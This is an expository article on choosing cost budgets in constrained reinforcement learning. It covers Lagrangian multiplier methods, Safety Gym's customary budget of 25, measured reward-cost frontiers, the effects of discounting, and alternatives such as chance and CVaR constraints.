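# Choosing Cost Budgets in Constrained Reinforcement Learning, and Why a Budget of Zero Is Hard to Train Against

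## Cost budgets and the multiplier that enforces them

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which stands for harm or risk. For example, the cost might be 1 at the moment a robot arm strikes a vase. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost under a limit that the designer picks, the cost budget. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) names autonomous vehicles and healthcare as natural uses, and cites work that applied the same idea to make language models less toxic.

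A designer could instead skip the budget and subtract cost from reward at a fixed rate, but the right rate is hard to guess. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. At a penalty rate of 1 the robot maximised reward and ran up massive costs, while at a rate of 5 it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. A budget avoids this guess, because a designer can state "at most so much cost per episode" without knowing how much reward the limit will forfeit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue more generally in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can convert a safety requirement into the correct penalty rate, or check the conversion, before running training.

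### The constrained problem

The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, a reward r and a cost c for each step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the budget d. A policy π is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. Rewards and costs at step t count with weight γ to the power t, so later steps matter less. Two averages over all the episodes a policy might produce then summarise it, the expected discounted reward and the expected discounted cost:

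J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

The constrained problem is to maximise J_R(π) over policies, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. A task may have several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough here. The constraint applies to the average cost, so single episodes may exceed the budget.

Many experiments drop the discount and constrain the episodic cost, the plain sum of costs in one episode. This greatly changes how much cost a given budget d allows. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 on one step in forty, evenly spread over a 1,000-step episode. Its episodic cost is 25, while its expected discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is about 2.5.

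In a simple one-step problem, the agent chooses between a shortcut, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a detour, with reward 0.5 and cost 0. If it takes the shortcut with probability p, its expected reward is p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p and its expected cost is p. Reward rises with p, and a budget of d limits p to at most d, so for any budget between 0 and 1 the best p is d and the best expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5d. With a budget of 0.2, the agent takes the shortcut one time in five and has an expected reward of 0.6. When d is 1 or more, the budget no longer limits the agent, so it always takes the shortcut.

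### The Lagrangian and the multiplier update

Realistic problems have no such direct solution, and the usual approach folds the constraint into the objective. The Lagrangian does this with a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, maximising L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc, since the term λd is the same for every policy. If a policy stays within the budget, the term subtracted from its reward in L is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as the reward. The maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best reward the budget allows, for any λ ≥ 0. The dual problem is to choose the λ that makes this bound as low as possible.

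Expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, so the usual textbook guarantee that the lowest bound equals the best reward achievable within the budget does not apply. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the two are still equal. The proof describes a policy by how often, with discounting, it visits each state and takes each action there. Reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies gives the frequencies of some policy, so the problem becomes a linear program. With neural networks rich enough to approximate any policy, the gap between the bound and the best reward can be made as small as one likes. The theorem requires Slater's condition, that some policy has a cost strictly under the budget. A zero budget with non-negative costs fails this condition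 because no policy can have a cost below zero.

In the shortcut problem, the Lagrangian is 0.5 + λd + p(0.5 − λ). The best response is p = 1 if λ is below 0.5 and p = 0 if λ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every p does equally well. The upper bound is lowest at λ = 0.5, where it equals 0.5 + 0.5d, the answer found by hand. So the right multiplier is 0.5, but knowing this does not tell the agent which p to use. More generally, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the optimal multiplier may be uninformative about the optimal policy.

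Training algorithms look for λ by small steps, alternating with improvements to the policy:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. The rule performs gradient descent on the Lagrangian with respect to λ, where the gradient is d − J_C(π), and the max keeps λ from going negative. λ rises when the cost is over the budget and falls when it is under. The rule sets no upper limit on λ, so λ can grow indefinitely if training fails to meet the budget.

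Small steps matter because minimising the multiplier's objective exactly for each fixed policy would make the multiplier flip between zero and its largest permitted value. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the mean cost c is fixed, this objective is λ(d − c), where d is the budget. Because it is linear in λ, its minimum is at λ = 0 if c is under the budget and at the largest permitted λ if c is over.

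λ can oscillate even when its steps are small. Suppose the shortcut problem has d = 0.2 and η = 0.1, λ starts at 0, and the agent responds perfectly to each value of λ. The agent takes the shortcut at a cost of 1, so λ rises by 0.08 per update and reaches 0.56 after seven updates. The agent then switches to the detour, its cost drops to 0, and λ falls by 0.02 per update until it is below 0.5 and the agent takes the shortcut again. From then on, the agent takes the shortcut in roughly one update in five. The average cost over updates meets the budget of 0.2, but no single policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.2.

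Neural network policies change more gradually than this, but Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed the same pattern of cost overshoot or oscillation in a majority of the simulated robot tasks they tried. They explain that the multiplier update adds up past violations, which makes it an integral controller, and a poorly tuned integral controller lags behind the quantity it regulates. Convergence proofs do not remove the problem, because they assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, and a slow multiplier can allow many over-budget policies during training.

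### The multiplier as a price

Once it has settled, the multiplier has a useful reading: it is the reward lost per unit of budget removed. Write V(d) for the best reward under budget d, and λ* for the multiplier that solves the dual problem at d. Since there is no gap, no policy can push the Lagrangian at λ* above V(d). Apply this to the best policy for some smaller budget d′. Its reward is V(d′) and its cost is at most d′, which gives

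V(d′) ≤ V(d) − λ* (d − d′)

Cutting the budget by one unit therefore loses at least λ* of reward, and for small cuts, where V is smooth, the loss is λ* per unit. Paternain and colleagues' argument also implies that V is concave, so each further unit cut loses at least as much reward as the one before, and λ* never falls as the budget shrinks. In the shortcut problem, V(d) = 0.5 + 0.5d for budgets between 0 and 1, so λ* is 0.5 there. Above 1, λ* is zero because extra budget does not increase reward.

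The multiplier is measured in reward per unit of cost, so a value of 5 may be large in one task and tiny in another. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right multiplier ten times larger. Stooke and colleagues ran one robot task with its rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, and got very different learning curves from the same settings. When they rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, the curves became nearly identical.

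### How much weight reward keeps

Most algorithms in use improve the policy through advantages. The reward advantage of an action is how much more future reward it brings than the policy's average behaviour in that state, and the cost advantage is the same comparison for cost. Estimating them usually takes two extra networks, called critics, one for future reward and one for future cost in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook account of the method. The algorithm then trains the policy on a single combined number:

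(reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

Stooke and colleagues introduce the division by 1 + λ for stability, because a large λ otherwise produces excessively large changes to the policy's parameters. For any given λ, it leaves the best policy unchanged, since it divides the whole objective by a constant. It does change how strongly each term affects the policy updates. Reward has weight 1/(1 + λ) and cost has weight λ/(1 + λ), which always add up to 1. The weights are equal at λ = 1, but reward's weight falls to a tenth at λ = 9 and a hundredth at λ = 99.

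In the shortcut problem, the combined advantage of the shortcut over the detour is (0.5 − λ)/(1 + λ). At λ = 9 this is −0.85, compared with −8.5 without the division by 1 + λ, so the step stays moderate. But the division also weakens the signal between choices that differ only in reward. If two detours were equally safe and one earned 0.5 more reward, the signal favouring the better one would fall from 0.5 at λ = 0 to 0.05 at λ = 9.

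The same experiments give some evidence that extreme weights hurt performance. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, a fast multiplier kept costs under control but made λ/(1 + λ) swing to its extremes, and long-run reward fell. Stooke and colleagues attribute the loss to these swings, and a steadier controller did let the agent keep learning from reward at every update.

### Two algorithms and a family of test tasks

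PPO-Lagrangian is the simplest application of this method. It adds a cost critic and a multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far one update can profit from changing the probability of an action. In each round, it runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, averages their episodic cost, moves λ up or down, computes the advantages, and takes several gradient steps on the policy before refitting the critics. Implementations differ in how they combine the two advantages. The code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a library that Ji and colleagues released, merges them with the formula above. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, which documents another library, applies PPO's limit only to the reward term, adds the cost term without it, and divides the result by 1 + λ. SafePO starts λ at 0.001 and updates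 it using the optimiser Adam with a learning rate of 0.035. Adam rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, so the first move is about 0.035 whether the policy is over budget by 1 or by 100. The multiplier and the critics are also mismatched, because the multiplier responds to undiscounted episodic cost while the critics use a discount factor of 0.99.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, computes a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over. It looks for the best new policy within a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy (a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed) is at most δ. It also requires a local estimate of the new policy's cost to stay within d. If the current policy is so far over budget that no policy in the region meets this requirement, CPO ignores reward for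 that update and steps in the direction that lowers cost. CPO comes with a bound on how far one update can overshoot d, which is √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This bound is loose, allowing an overshoot of about 1,400 times ε when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. If the cost per step is 0 or 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below roughly 0.07.

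Results for the two approaches conflict. In the 2017 experiments, CPO held cost close to the limit, while a multiplier method often overshot or overcorrected. Ray and colleagues found the reverse on 18 harder tasks with a budget of 25. On a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1 for both reward and excess cost, PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.24 for reward and 0.026 for excess cost, while CPO scored 0.78 and 0.59. PPO-Lagrangian gave up reward to comply, and on the six tasks with a four-legged robot its reward score was 0.0. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's excess cost to approximation errors. However, they left out a learned predictor of failures that the original CPO experiments used, and they caution that their tuning by hand does not show any algorithm at its best. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) also describes CPO's recovery from violations as often difficult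 to achieve.

Those 18 tasks belong to Safety Gym, which OpenAI researchers built, and Safety-Gymnasium is its maintained successor. In both, a simulated robot moves about an arena. The robot can be a simple point that turns and drives, a wheeled car or a four-legged "doggo", and Ji and colleagues added a racecar and an ant. In Goal the robot drives to a series of target positions, in Button it presses the highlighted button, and in Push it moves a box to a target. Circle rewards running around a circle, Run rewards crossing the map, and Velocity rewards moving fast. The robot incurs costs by entering hazards (marked areas on the floor with no physical resistance), touching or displacing fragile vases, hitting pillars or moving objects called gremlins, pressing the wrong button, or crossing the boundary in Circle. In Velocity, the cost comes from the robot's speed. Safety Gym's default cost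 is 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a budget of 25 allows unsafe interactions on one step in 40, on average. Ray and colleagues built the costs into the environments but deliberately left the budget for the system's human designer to choose.

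## How the budget is set in practice

The constrained problem takes the budget d as given, but a person has to choose it. In experiments on simulated robots, researchers have often used 25, a value that goes back to the 2019 Safety Gym paper.

### Where the limit of 25 came from

Ray and colleagues set d to 25 in every constrained run of their Safety Gym experiments. They list the number among the training settings, next to network and batch sizes, and give no reason for it. They also use the matching rate of 0.025 per step to judge whether the average cost over a whole training run, including early mistakes, stayed within the budget.

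In the same paper, Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements saturate, meaning that at some level of cost the system meets the requirement and reducing cost further no longer makes it usefully safer. On this view the budget should be set at that level, and someone who knows the application should be able to explain why 25 is safe enough and 30 is not. Nobody can explain that for Safety Gym, where a hazard is a marked circle on a simulated floor. The benchmark uses 25 as if it were a saturation point, but that number isn't based on any safety requirement.

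The choice of 25 still matters, because Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that meets it. An agent with a high reward and a cost of 26 ranks below one that stands still. The same budget is also much stricter on some tasks than on others. Safety Gym's level 2 layouts contain more hazards than its level 1 layouts, and PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of the reward of unconstrained PPO on level 1 but only 13% on level 2. A Lagrangian version of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an older relative of PPO, kept 51% on level 1 and 15% on level 2.

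Later software kept the same budget. SafePO's example code sets the cost limit to 25.0 alongside its multiplier settings. According to its documentation, its training lengths also match Safety Gym's. Anyone who runs such code unchanged uses Safety Gym's 2019 budget without having chosen it.

A budget of 25 also appears in *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), a separate collection of 16 robot tasks built on a different physics engine. Nine of the tasks have a budget of 25, three have 10 and four have 0.2. Episodes last at most 250 steps in some tasks and 1,000 in others, so a budget of 25 allows a ball rolling down an avenue an average cost of 0.1 per step, four times the 0.025 it allows a four-legged robot running down the same kind of avenue.

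### What a budget costs on eight tasks

The reward lost under a given budget has to be measured by experiment. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) did this on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their March 2026 revision reports 2,480 training runs, 2,000 of which used a fixed multiplier. They tested 25 multipliers, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, with 10 random seeds for each multiplier and task. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and they averaged return (the total reward of an episode) and cost over the last 5% of training. They plotted return against cost for all 25 multipliers to estimate a frontier, the most return the method can earn at each level of cost. The slope of the frontier at a given budget is the return gained per unit increase in that budget.

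The other 480 runs, at two specific budgets per task, were used to compare a fixed multiplier picked from the sweep, a multiplier updated by the ordinary gradient rule, and one set by a controller of the kind Stooke and colleagues proposed. All the runs used their rescaling of the cost gradient, which makes multipliers comparable across tasks.

The frontiers have different shapes. In PointCircle1 (the name gives the robot, the task and the difficulty level), return drops steeply when cost falls below about 20, and raising the budget above that level adds little return. In PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant. In HopperVelocity, where a one-legged robot must hop forward without exceeding a speed limit, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again above that.

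That last shape cannot be the true best return for each budget, because the true curve is concave, so it never gets steeper as the budget grows. The Hopper curve shows the returns PPO reached in 35 million steps, averaged over seeds and smoothed. A frontier also depends on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test on PointCircle1, Spoor and colleagues got a differently shaped and less favourable curve with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience.

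The table gives the return, with cost in brackets, for the gradient-updated multiplier at both budgets. It also lists the budgets that Spoor and colleagues recommend for future tests.

| Task | Tighter budget | Looser budget | Recommended budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | at 10: 42.4 (9.6) | at 25: 41.8 (19.9) | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal1 | at 10: 6.6 (9.1) | at 25: 22.8 (25.5) | 15, 40 |
| PointButton1 | at 10: 0.5 (7.8) | at 25: 5.6 (26.7) | 50, 150 |
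| PointPush1 | at 10: 0.6 (8.9) | at 25: 4.4 (25.4) | 10, 50 |
| HopperVelocity | at 25: 1,683 (24.5) | at 400: 1,683 (357.8) | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2dVelocity | at 25: 3,128 (22.6) | at 400: 3,400 (381.7) | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | at 25: 2,746 (22.3) | at 400: 2,940 (315.4) | 5, 400 |
| AntVelocity | at 25: 3,387 (27.8) | at 400: 2,727 (323.5) | 5, 400 |

Cutting the budget from 25 to 10 removed 71% of the return in PointGoal1, while the small change in PointCircle1 was well within the spread between seeds. The same cut doubled the best fixed multiplier in PointGoal1, from 2.31 to 4.67, but raised it only from 0.8 to 1.07 in PointCircle1. One fixed multiplier in PointCircle1 gave a return of 43.4 at a cost of 3.9, so the steep part of the frontier between return and cost there probably starts well below the cost of 20 that the smoothed curve suggests.

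On the velocity tasks, a budget 16 times larger raised return little with the gradient-updated multiplier. In HopperVelocity, cost rose from about 25 to 358, but return stayed the same. Spoor and colleagues nonetheless call the velocity tasks more restrictive than the navigation tasks because their frontiers are steeper. They attribute the steeper frontiers to the different scales of return and cost, which weakens the comparison. Returns on the velocity tasks run into the thousands, so a slope that is steep in raw units can correspond to a small proportional loss of return.

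The best method also depended on the budget. In PointPush1, only the gradient update had an average cost under the budget at 10, and only the controller did at 25. The gradient update exceeded the budget of 25 by 0.35, far less than the standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds. Because results depend on the budget, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every algorithm at several budgets, with at least one from a steep part of the frontier and one from a flatter part. None of their recommended budgets is 25. Their recommendations are for comparing algorithms and don't cover how much cost anyone should accept.

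### One budget for every task

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, study how to learn a cost function from a judge's choice of the safer episode in each pair. They compare three methods of this kind, including their own, with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true costs. Their main experiments use a budget of 20 for Goal, 35 for Push, 40 for Button and 5 for three tasks with a speed limit. They argue that a uniform budget would be either too loose to constrain easy tasks or too tight for hard tasks to be feasible. A separate experiment tests several tasks with the same low budget.

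To check, Li and colleagues repeated the experiments with a budget of 20 on every task. Goal's budget was already 20, and PPO-Lagrangian's return there was 23.5. On Push, the return fell from 4.8 to 1.8 for PPO-Lagrangian, from 3.2 to 1.8 for their own method, and from 4.1 to 1.9 and 1.1 to 0.7 for the other two. They report that returns on Push and Button fell to near zero for all four methods, too low to distinguish them. On the three speed-limit tasks, the budget rose from 5 to 20 and PPO-Lagrangian's return rose by 1% to 7%.

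"Near zero" is a little strong for Push, where PPO-Lagrangian still got 38% of the return it had at a budget of 35. The budget of 20 was feasible there, since PPO-Lagrangian met it with a cost of 19.8. It lost most of its return at that budget, but the experiment does not show how much of the loss any algorithm would suffer and how much comes from the training method. Spoor and colleagues got returns of 4.4 on Push and 5.6 on Button at a budget of 25. Returns might fall sharply between 25 and 20, or the results might differ only because the two groups used different code and settings.

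Scaling the budget with difficulty solves the benchmark's problem because the algorithms can then earn reward on every task. The rule would be odd for a real system, since it allows the most violations where the hazards are densest. A hospital, for example, does not accept more collisions from a delivery robot just because its corridors are crowded.

### Four ways to choose the number

Copying a default budget takes no effort and keeps results comparable with earlier papers, so it makes sense when reproducing a benchmark. Outside the benchmark the number no longer means the same thing, because its meaning depends on episode length, on what counts as one unit of cost and on whether the algorithm discounts cost. For example, copying an episodic budget of 25 into an algorithm that constrains discounted cost can relax the requirement about tenfold.

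A designer can also train one policy without any constraint, measure its cost and set the budget to a fraction of that cost, say a quarter. This needs only one extra training run and adjusts the budget to the scale of the task. However, the fraction does not predict how much return the constrained policy will lose. In Gronauer, a budget of 25 was about 31% of the unconstrained policy's cost on BallCircle, 24% on AntReach and 3% on AntRun. The Lagrangian version of TRPO, tuned separately for each task, kept 96%, 32% and 63% of the unconstrained return on those tasks, respectively.

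Setting the budget as a fraction of the unconstrained policy's cost also makes for a flawed safety requirement, because the more harm that policy causes, the more harm the budget permits. If a designer raises the reward for speed and the unconstrained robot then hits twice as many vases, the budget doubles even though the vases are just as fragile as before.

Sweeping the frontier, as Spoor and colleagues did, lets a designer see how much return each budget sacrifices before choosing one. It takes by far the most computation of any option. Each of their runs took about 23 processor core-hours, so the 250 runs behind one task's frontier took about 5,750. The sweep also needs a simulator, since many of its policies are unsafe by design. It can also give the wrong multiplier for a given budget. In PointCircle1, the fixed multiplier they chose for a budget of 25 produced a cost of 4.8, which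 they attribute to smoothing.

A sweep can also fail in the shortcut problem, where no fixed multiplier reliably delivers a cost of 0.2, so the sweep finds only the two ends of the frontier. Even a perfect frontier shows how much reward is lost at each level of safety, but not how much safety the application needs. A designer who picks the point where the curve bends is basing the safety requirement on the reward function.

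Deriving the budget from a stated risk is the only approach that starts from the harm, and it is the one that fits the idea of saturation. It requires a cost with a meaningful unit, a known episode length, and a tolerated rate of harm. Some benchmark budgets can be interpreted this way. In Gronauer's Gather tasks, a robot collects apples and incurs cost when it touches a bomb, under a budget of 0.2. If each touch has a cost of 1, the budget allows an average of one touched bomb every five episodes. A budget of 25 hazard steps is harder to interpret because it could mean one long crossing or 25 brief ones.

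Suppose at most one episode in 100 may contain a violation, and each violation costs at least 1. An episodic budget of 0.01 is then sufficient, because the average cost per episode is at least the fraction of episodes that contain a violation. But this budget can be far stricter than necessary. If a robot that enters a hazard typically stays for 25 steps, and each step costs 1, a budget of 0.01 allows this in only one episode in 2,500. The designer can avoid this by charging the cost once per entry instead of once per step.

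A derived budget may also be too strict for training to work well. On the four-legged ant robot, the four constrained algorithms that Gronauer tested kept between 8% and 14% of the unconstrained return under the 0.2 budget. Many designers therefore end up adjusting the budget anyway. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) complain in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the threshold often needs much tuning and prior knowledge of the environment. They also consider a limit that allows a positive average cost unsuitable for requirements such as collision avoidance.

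These approaches work better together. A designer can derive a budget from the risk, then train a few policies with budgets above and below it to see how much reward the constraint sacrifices. If the loss is too large, the designer can look for a better algorithm, change the task or decide against deploying the system. The designer can also raise the budget, but that is then an explicit decision to accept more harm.

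### Training with a stricter budget than the one required

A designer can train against a lower budget than the required one, to allow for methods that comply on average but exceed the budget in many runs. In PointButton1 at a budget of 25, the controller's cost averaged 24.9 over 10 seeds, with a standard deviation of 8.4 between seeds, so nearly half the runs probably exceeded the budget. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with stricter limits for this reason, but they did not test it.

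Li and colleagues tested training against a lower budget on Goal, where the true budget was 20. One of their comparison methods learns costs that are too low on average, so its policies reached a true cost of 27.0 while satisfying the learned constraint. Retraining it with targets of 18, 15 and 10 reduced the true cost, but they report that the balance of return and safety stayed worse than with their own method, which corrects the learned costs. They add that the right offset varies by task, and that nobody can compute one when the true budget exists only implicitly in people's judgements. Their experiment concerns a systematic error in the cost, so a designer who measures cost correctly and worries only about variation between runs is in a better position.

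For that designer the price of a margin depends on the local slope of the frontier, and Goal gives a fairly consistent picture across the two groups:

- At costs between 8 and 9, returns were about 6. Spoor and colleagues reached this point with a fixed multiplier and with the gradient update, and Li and colleagues reached it with a method whose learned costs were too high.
- At costs between 18 and 21, Li and colleagues measured returns of about 23.5.
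- At a cost of about 25.5, Spoor and colleagues measured returns of about 23 to 24.

The groups used different code, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, someone who needs a cost of 25 on Goal could probably train at 20 and lose almost no return, while training at 10 would lose most of it. The drop lies somewhere between 9 and 18, and a designer who has not looked at the frontier could easily choose a margin large enough to put the training budget past it.

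The spread between runs gives a first estimate of the margin needed. For the gradient update on Goal at a budget of 25, the standard deviation was about 0.6, so training at 24 would bring most runs under 25 if the spread stayed the same. The controller's standard deviation on Button was 8.4, so the training budget would have to be about 17 to bring even a run one standard deviation above the mean under 25. A margin that large would probably reduce return considerably, since the gradient update's return on Button fell from 5.6 to 0.5 between budgets of 25 and 10. Reducing the spread would be better there.

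Exploration noise also affects the margin. During training, a policy adds randomness to its actions, and the multiplier responds to the cost of those noisy actions, but the deployed policy may act without noise. If the noise causes violations, a policy that meets the budget with noise already has some margin without it, so the designer should measure cost under deployment conditions before adding more margin. Gronauer gradually reduced the noise to zero and found this crucial for meeting the budget towards the end of training.

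A stricter budget helps only if the method's cost falls with it. On Goal, lowering the budget from 25 to 10 reduced the controller's average cost only from 30.8 to 27.5, still above the original budget of 25. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the controller, so a better-tuned one might have reduced the cost further.

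## What a positive budget permits

The designer of a delivery robot usually wants collisions to almost never happen, but a cost budget limits only a discounted average. Discounting gives late collisions very little weight, and averaging lets collision-free episodes offset terrible ones. A policy can therefore satisfy the budget and still behave in a way the designer would never accept.

### How discounting shrinks late violations

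At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has a weight of 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. About 150 such violations have the same total weight as one violation at the first step.

To convert an episodic budget into a discounted one, assume that every step has the same average cost c̄. Over T steps the episodic cost is T c̄, and the discounted cost is c̄ (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)), which equals c̄ (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). Eliminating c̄ shows that an episodic budget d corresponds to a discounted budget of

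d × (1 − γ^T) / (T (1 − γ))

For 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the multiplying factor is almost exactly 0.1, so the episodic budget of 25 becomes the discounted budget of 2.5 mentioned earlier. For a 250-step episode, the same episodic budget becomes 9.2.

The conversion fails when costs cluster in time. A robot that incurs no cost for 367 steps and then a cost of 1 on each of the remaining 633 has a discounted cost of just under 2.5, so it meets the converted budget even though its episodic cost is 633. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 on each of its first 25 steps and none afterward has an episodic cost of only 25, but its discounted cost is 22, nearly nine times the converted budget.

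Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) explain in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that a discounted sum has the same average as a plain sum over an episode that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, such an episode lasts 100 steps on average, and the first 300 steps of a 1,000-step task carry 95% of the total discount weight.

SafePO still penalizes violations late in an episode. Its multiplier follows undiscounted episodic cost. Only the critics discount, and each advantage discounts from the step where the agent acts. A collision at step 500 therefore has almost full weight when the algorithm evaluates the action at step 499. The weight is small only when the consequence takes a long time to arrive, as when a choice at step 100 leads to a collision at step 600. SafePO also applies a second factor of 0.95 when it estimates advantages,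 so observed costs lose about 6% of their weight per step and the critic's predictions fill in the rest. The multiplier enforces the episodic budget, but the policy updates give little credit to early choices that prevent late violations.

Other researchers convert the budget. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) converts the episodic budget into the critic's discounted units before comparing it with the critic's estimate. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns Safety-Gymnasium's budget of 25 into a per-step threshold of d(1 − γ), the steady cost that a discounted budget of d allows. This formula treats the episodic budget as a discounted one. At γ = 0.99 it gives 0.25 per step, while an episodic budget of 25 over 1,000 steps allows only 0.025. The method uses the threshold in a different kind of constraint, so the factor of ten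 does not carry over directly to its results.

A designer can also discount cost less than reward. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) gives reward and cost separate discount factors and lets either one equal 1. At a cost discount of 0.999, a violation at step 500 has a weight of 0.61 and an episodic budget of 25 becomes 15.8. *ProSh* (2025) describes separate discount factors as common practice but points out that when the two differ, there may be no optimal policy that decides from the current state alone, so the agent may have to take its history into account.

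### Three policies with the same average cost

Discounting is avoidable, so the rest of the comparison uses plain episodic cost. Suppose that episodes last 1,000 steps, each step in violation costs 1, and the budget is 25. Each of these policies meets it exactly:

- The scattered policy commits 25 separate one-step violations in every episode, at random times.
- The lingering policy commits one unbroken violation of 25 steps in every episode, also at a random time.
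- The rare-disaster policy violates on all 1,000 steps of one episode in 40, and never in the other 39.

None of these policies fits the description "collisions almost never happen". The scattered and lingering policies have violations in every episode, which is the main objection to average budgets in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023). Such a budget allows violations in every episode as long as their total stays within it, whereas in autonomous driving a single collision is unacceptable. The rare-disaster policy has no violations 97.5% of the time, but its failures are about as severe as they can be.

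A constraint on average cost can also make gambling optimal. In the shortcut problem with a budget of 0.2, the best policy commits a violation in one episode out of five. *ProSh* gives a similar example with a budget of 0.5, where the best policy picks between two actions with equal probability, and one of the resulting paths costs more than the budget. As Kurečka and colleagues explain, a 50/50 gamble on a cost of C uses at least C/2 of the budget whether the agent wins or loses, so winning leaves no extra budget for later. They find that two earlier planning algorithms updated the remaining budget incorrectly after random choices, and so could break the constraint even when they had already found a way to satisfy it.

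Other measures separate the three policies:

| Measure | Scattered | Lingering | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average episodic cost | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Episodes with any violation | 100% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Episodes with a cost above 25 | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of episodes | 25 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Longest run of violations in an episode | 1 | 25 | 1,000 or 0 |
| Average cost at each step | 0.025 | about 0.025 | 0.025 |

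### Limits on probability, on the tail and on each step

A chance constraint limits the share of episodes with any violation. If S is the set of safe states, it requires

P(the state stays in S at every step) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the tolerated share. This is the closest match to "collisions almost never happen", provided that the designer decides what "almost never" means per episode. A δ of 0.01 sounds strict, but a robot that makes 100 deliveries a day would then be allowed an average of one delivery with a collision every day.

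At δ = 0.01 a chance constraint rules out all three policies. At δ = 0.05 it allows only the rare-disaster policy, because it limits how often bad episodes occur, regardless of how bad they are. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses a different version, which requires an episode's discounted cost to stay within d with probability at least 1 − δ. With undiscounted costs, d = 25 and δ = 0.01, that version allows the scattered and lingering policies and rules out the rare-disaster one. A designer who writes "with high probability" therefore still has to specify whether any violation counts or only a large total.

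Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. The rare-disaster policy has a CVaR of 1,000 at the 1% level, 500 at 5% (half of those episodes are disasters and half are clean), 50 at 50%, and 25 at 100%, which is the ordinary average. The scattered and lingering policies would therefore satisfy a CVaR limit of 25 at the 5% level, while the rare-disaster policy would exceed it by a factor of 20.

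The usual formula, given in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024), averages the cost over episodes at or above the value at risk, which is the cost that only a share α of episodes exceed. The rare-disaster policy's value at risk at 5% is zero, because 97.5% of its episodes cost nothing. Every episode costs at least zero, so the formula averages over all of them and returns 25 instead of 500, the average over the worst 5%. When many episodes cost nothing, as a safe policy's should, it is better to average the worst share directly.

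Eckel and colleagues propose a measure called the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). It divides each episode's longest unbroken run of steps with a cost by the episode's length, takes the largest result in each batch of episodes, and averages these maxima over training. Their example compares two paths of similar total cost around a forbidden zone, one with a longest run of 8 steps and the other with 3. They argue that the longer run is more harmful and less useful for learning, because it gives the agent little information about where the zone's edge lies.

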